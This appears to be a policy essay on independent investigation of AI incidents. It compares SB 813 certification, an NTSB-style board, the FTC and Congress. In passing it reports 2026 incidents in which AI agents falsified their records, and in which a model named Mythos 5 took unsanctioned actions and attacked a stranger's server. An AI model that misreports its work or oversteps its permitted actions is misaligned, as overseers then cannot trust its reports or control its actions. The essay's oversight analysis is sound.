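California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would combine private expertise with public control. In the version from that spring, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models and applications. An applicant would submit a plan for reducing serious risks, such as cyberattacks and models escaping human control. The licence would last three years, and the attorney general could revoke it if the organisation ignored its plan or lost its independence from the AI industry.

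Certification would be voluntary, but a developer could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage that a certified model had caused. The verifier could withdraw the certificate from a developer that failed to meet its requirements. This would give the verifier some power to demand evidence without a subpoena, at least from companies worried about lawsuits.

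The main weakness is that developers could choose their verifier and would probably pay for the service. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient, much as credit rating agencies gave high grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The attorney general's power to revoke a licence is meant to prevent this, but it would work only if the state had enough experts to notice that a verifier was lowering its standards.

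If the organisation that certified a model also investigated its failure, it would be examining its own mistake as well as the developer's, and it would have an incentive to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the failure. The certifier can supply its records and knowledge of the system, but someone else should lead the investigation.

### The transportation board model

The United States dealt with this conflict in transport by separating investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s because investigators may need to criticise the department's rules and inspectors. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

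An investigation of a major air accident runs roughly as follows:

1. A team of specialists travels to the site and takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders.
2. The board invites organisations that can provide technical help to join as "parties". These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and always include the FAA. Lawyers and insurers may not take part.
3. Staff from the board lead groups that study the engines, the weather, the crew's actions and so on. The parties help to establish the facts.
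4. The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, without naming a cause.
5. Its staff analyse the evidence without the parties, though the parties may submit their own proposed conclusions.
6. The board votes on the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, often one to two years after the accident.

The board can subpoena witnesses and records and inspect premises, but it cannot fine anyone or order repairs. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but it may reject them. Plaintiffs cannot use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. These limits make it easier for companies to cooperate, and the board can use its subpoena power if they refuse.

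The party system gives a small agency access to the people who know the aircraft best. It also brings in organisations that expect lawsuits and would like the board to blame somebody else, so the board keeps control of the investigation. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing. In the AI cases of 2026, by contrast, the company could cut off the investigators' access.

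The board has also investigated an AI failure. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The board found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures had contributed. A public body with no special mandate for AI was able to obtain the data, follow the software's decisions and explain both the technical fault and the company's part in it.

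Investigating a language model would be harder than investigating the Uber system, which sorted objects into a few categories. The OpenAI agents wrote millions of words and falsified some of their records. An AI board would need the power to make a company preserve and rerun a model, which has no close equivalent in a plane crash investigation. It would also have to work faster, because a company may release several new models in the time an air accident investigation takes. The 30-day preliminary report would work well for AI incidents too.

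Federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing the audio of cockpit recordings, but the agency can publish the relevant parts of a written transcript. An AI investigation board could likewise keep full chains of thought confidential and publish the passages that support its findings. The AI board would choose the passages rather than leaving the choice to the company.

| | Invited evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Licensed verifier under SB 813 | Board like the NTSB |
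|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | METR takes no fee but accepts free tokens | Same for METR; others may charge | Developers would probably pay | Public funds |
| Personal ties | Vary with the evaluator | Likely to grow over time | The state could set limits | Ethics rules for officials |
| Scope | Company and evaluator negotiate it | Broad, within the company's terms | Follows a plan that the state approves | The board decides, within the law |
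| Access | Whatever the company offers | Similar to an employee's | Whatever certification requires | Records, premises and witnesses |
| Publication | Company may have redaction rights | Company can redact but not veto at Anthropic | Reports to the state | The board publishes, with limits on secrets |
| Compulsion | None | None | Threat of losing the certificate | Subpoenas |
| Can the company end it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by giving up certification | No |

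A public board passes more of these tests than the other models, but it depends on the government. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. An AI board might come under similar pressure if its findings threatened an industry the administration wanted to promote.

A public body can also have a direct stake in the result of an investigation. In October, the UK AI Security Institute published an independent report on the incident in its own tests, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute is well placed to judge why Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but less well placed to judge its own decision to connect the model to the internet. METR would not be an ideal replacement either, because the institute is one of its donors.

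### Proposals for a federal investigator

No federal agency is specifically responsible for finding out why a frontier model failed. Arnold and Llerena propose a lead agency that would only investigate specific incidents, while Ortega proposes one that could also give developers orders.

Arnold and Llerena's narrower approach seems better for finding causes. An agency that can issue orders may act faster, but companies will treat its investigators as opponents. The agency may also be reluctant to find that its earlier orders contributed to a failure. A separate government agency could hold the power to issue orders and act on the investigators' findings.

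The United States has tried something similar for hacking. In 2022, the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and experts from private companies, to study major incidents. The board had no subpoena power, but its 2024 report on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service exposed an inaccuracy in Microsoft's published account of how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial key. Microsoft had admitted the error to the board but corrected it publicly only four months later, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

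This suggests that a public board can improve a company's account even without legal force. But Microsoft sells a great deal to the government and had strong reasons to cooperate. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were studying another Chinese hacking campaign. A board that Congress created and gave its own budget would be harder to dismantle.

A board would still need people who understand frontier models. The government has some at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models through voluntary agreements with companies but cannot compel them to hand over evidence. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the center's annual budget. Congress could pay for a larger staff, but in the meantime the board could hire METR, Redwood or university researchers for particular cases.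 They would work for the board, which would decide the scope of their work and what to publish.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Existing investigative powers belong to bodies with other purposes. Senator Blumenthal asked many of the right questions in his September letter to OpenAI, but a letter from one senator has no legal force. An invitation to testify has none either, so Sam Altman was able to decline one.

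A Senate committee can subpoena documents and testimony. Issuing a subpoena usually requires the agreement of the chair or a majority of members, so one party can often block it. Someone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, though the process can be slow. Few committee staff could analyse a million transcripts. Senators therefore depend on witnesses such as METR's president, Chris Painter, who can tell them only what companies have allowed METR to disclose. Committees are better at making executives answer for their decisions under oath and say, for example, who knew about the message board in May.

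The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demand.

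The FTC can therefore compel evidence, which METR cannot do. But it investigates whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for instance by exaggerating how well its safeguards work. It can determine that without finding out why a model attacked a stranger's server. Its staff are mainly lawyers and economists, with some technologists, and would probably need outside help to interpret chains of thought. The public may also learn little from the documents, because the FTC keeps most investigative material confidential unless it brings a case.

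Companies are also likely to be more guarded with an agency that can take them to court. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. An engineer who would speak openly to METR may want a lawyer present when talking to the FTC.

The FTC could still help make outside evaluation more independent. Its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook required the company to hire an outside assessor whom the FTC could approve or remove. The assessor had to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on what managers said. A settlement with an AI company could include the same terms and add a duty to investigate serious incidents. The company would pay the assessor but could not replace it for being too critical.

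Companies that want to show good faith could sign agreements with evaluators before the next incident, without waiting for a settlement or a new law. In these agreements, they could give up the right to end an investigation once it has begun and name someone outside the company to settle disputes over redactions. The agreements could also require companies to preserve the model and transcripts as soon as the evaluator asks, because the most useful evidence may be gone by the time the two sides have negotiated access.
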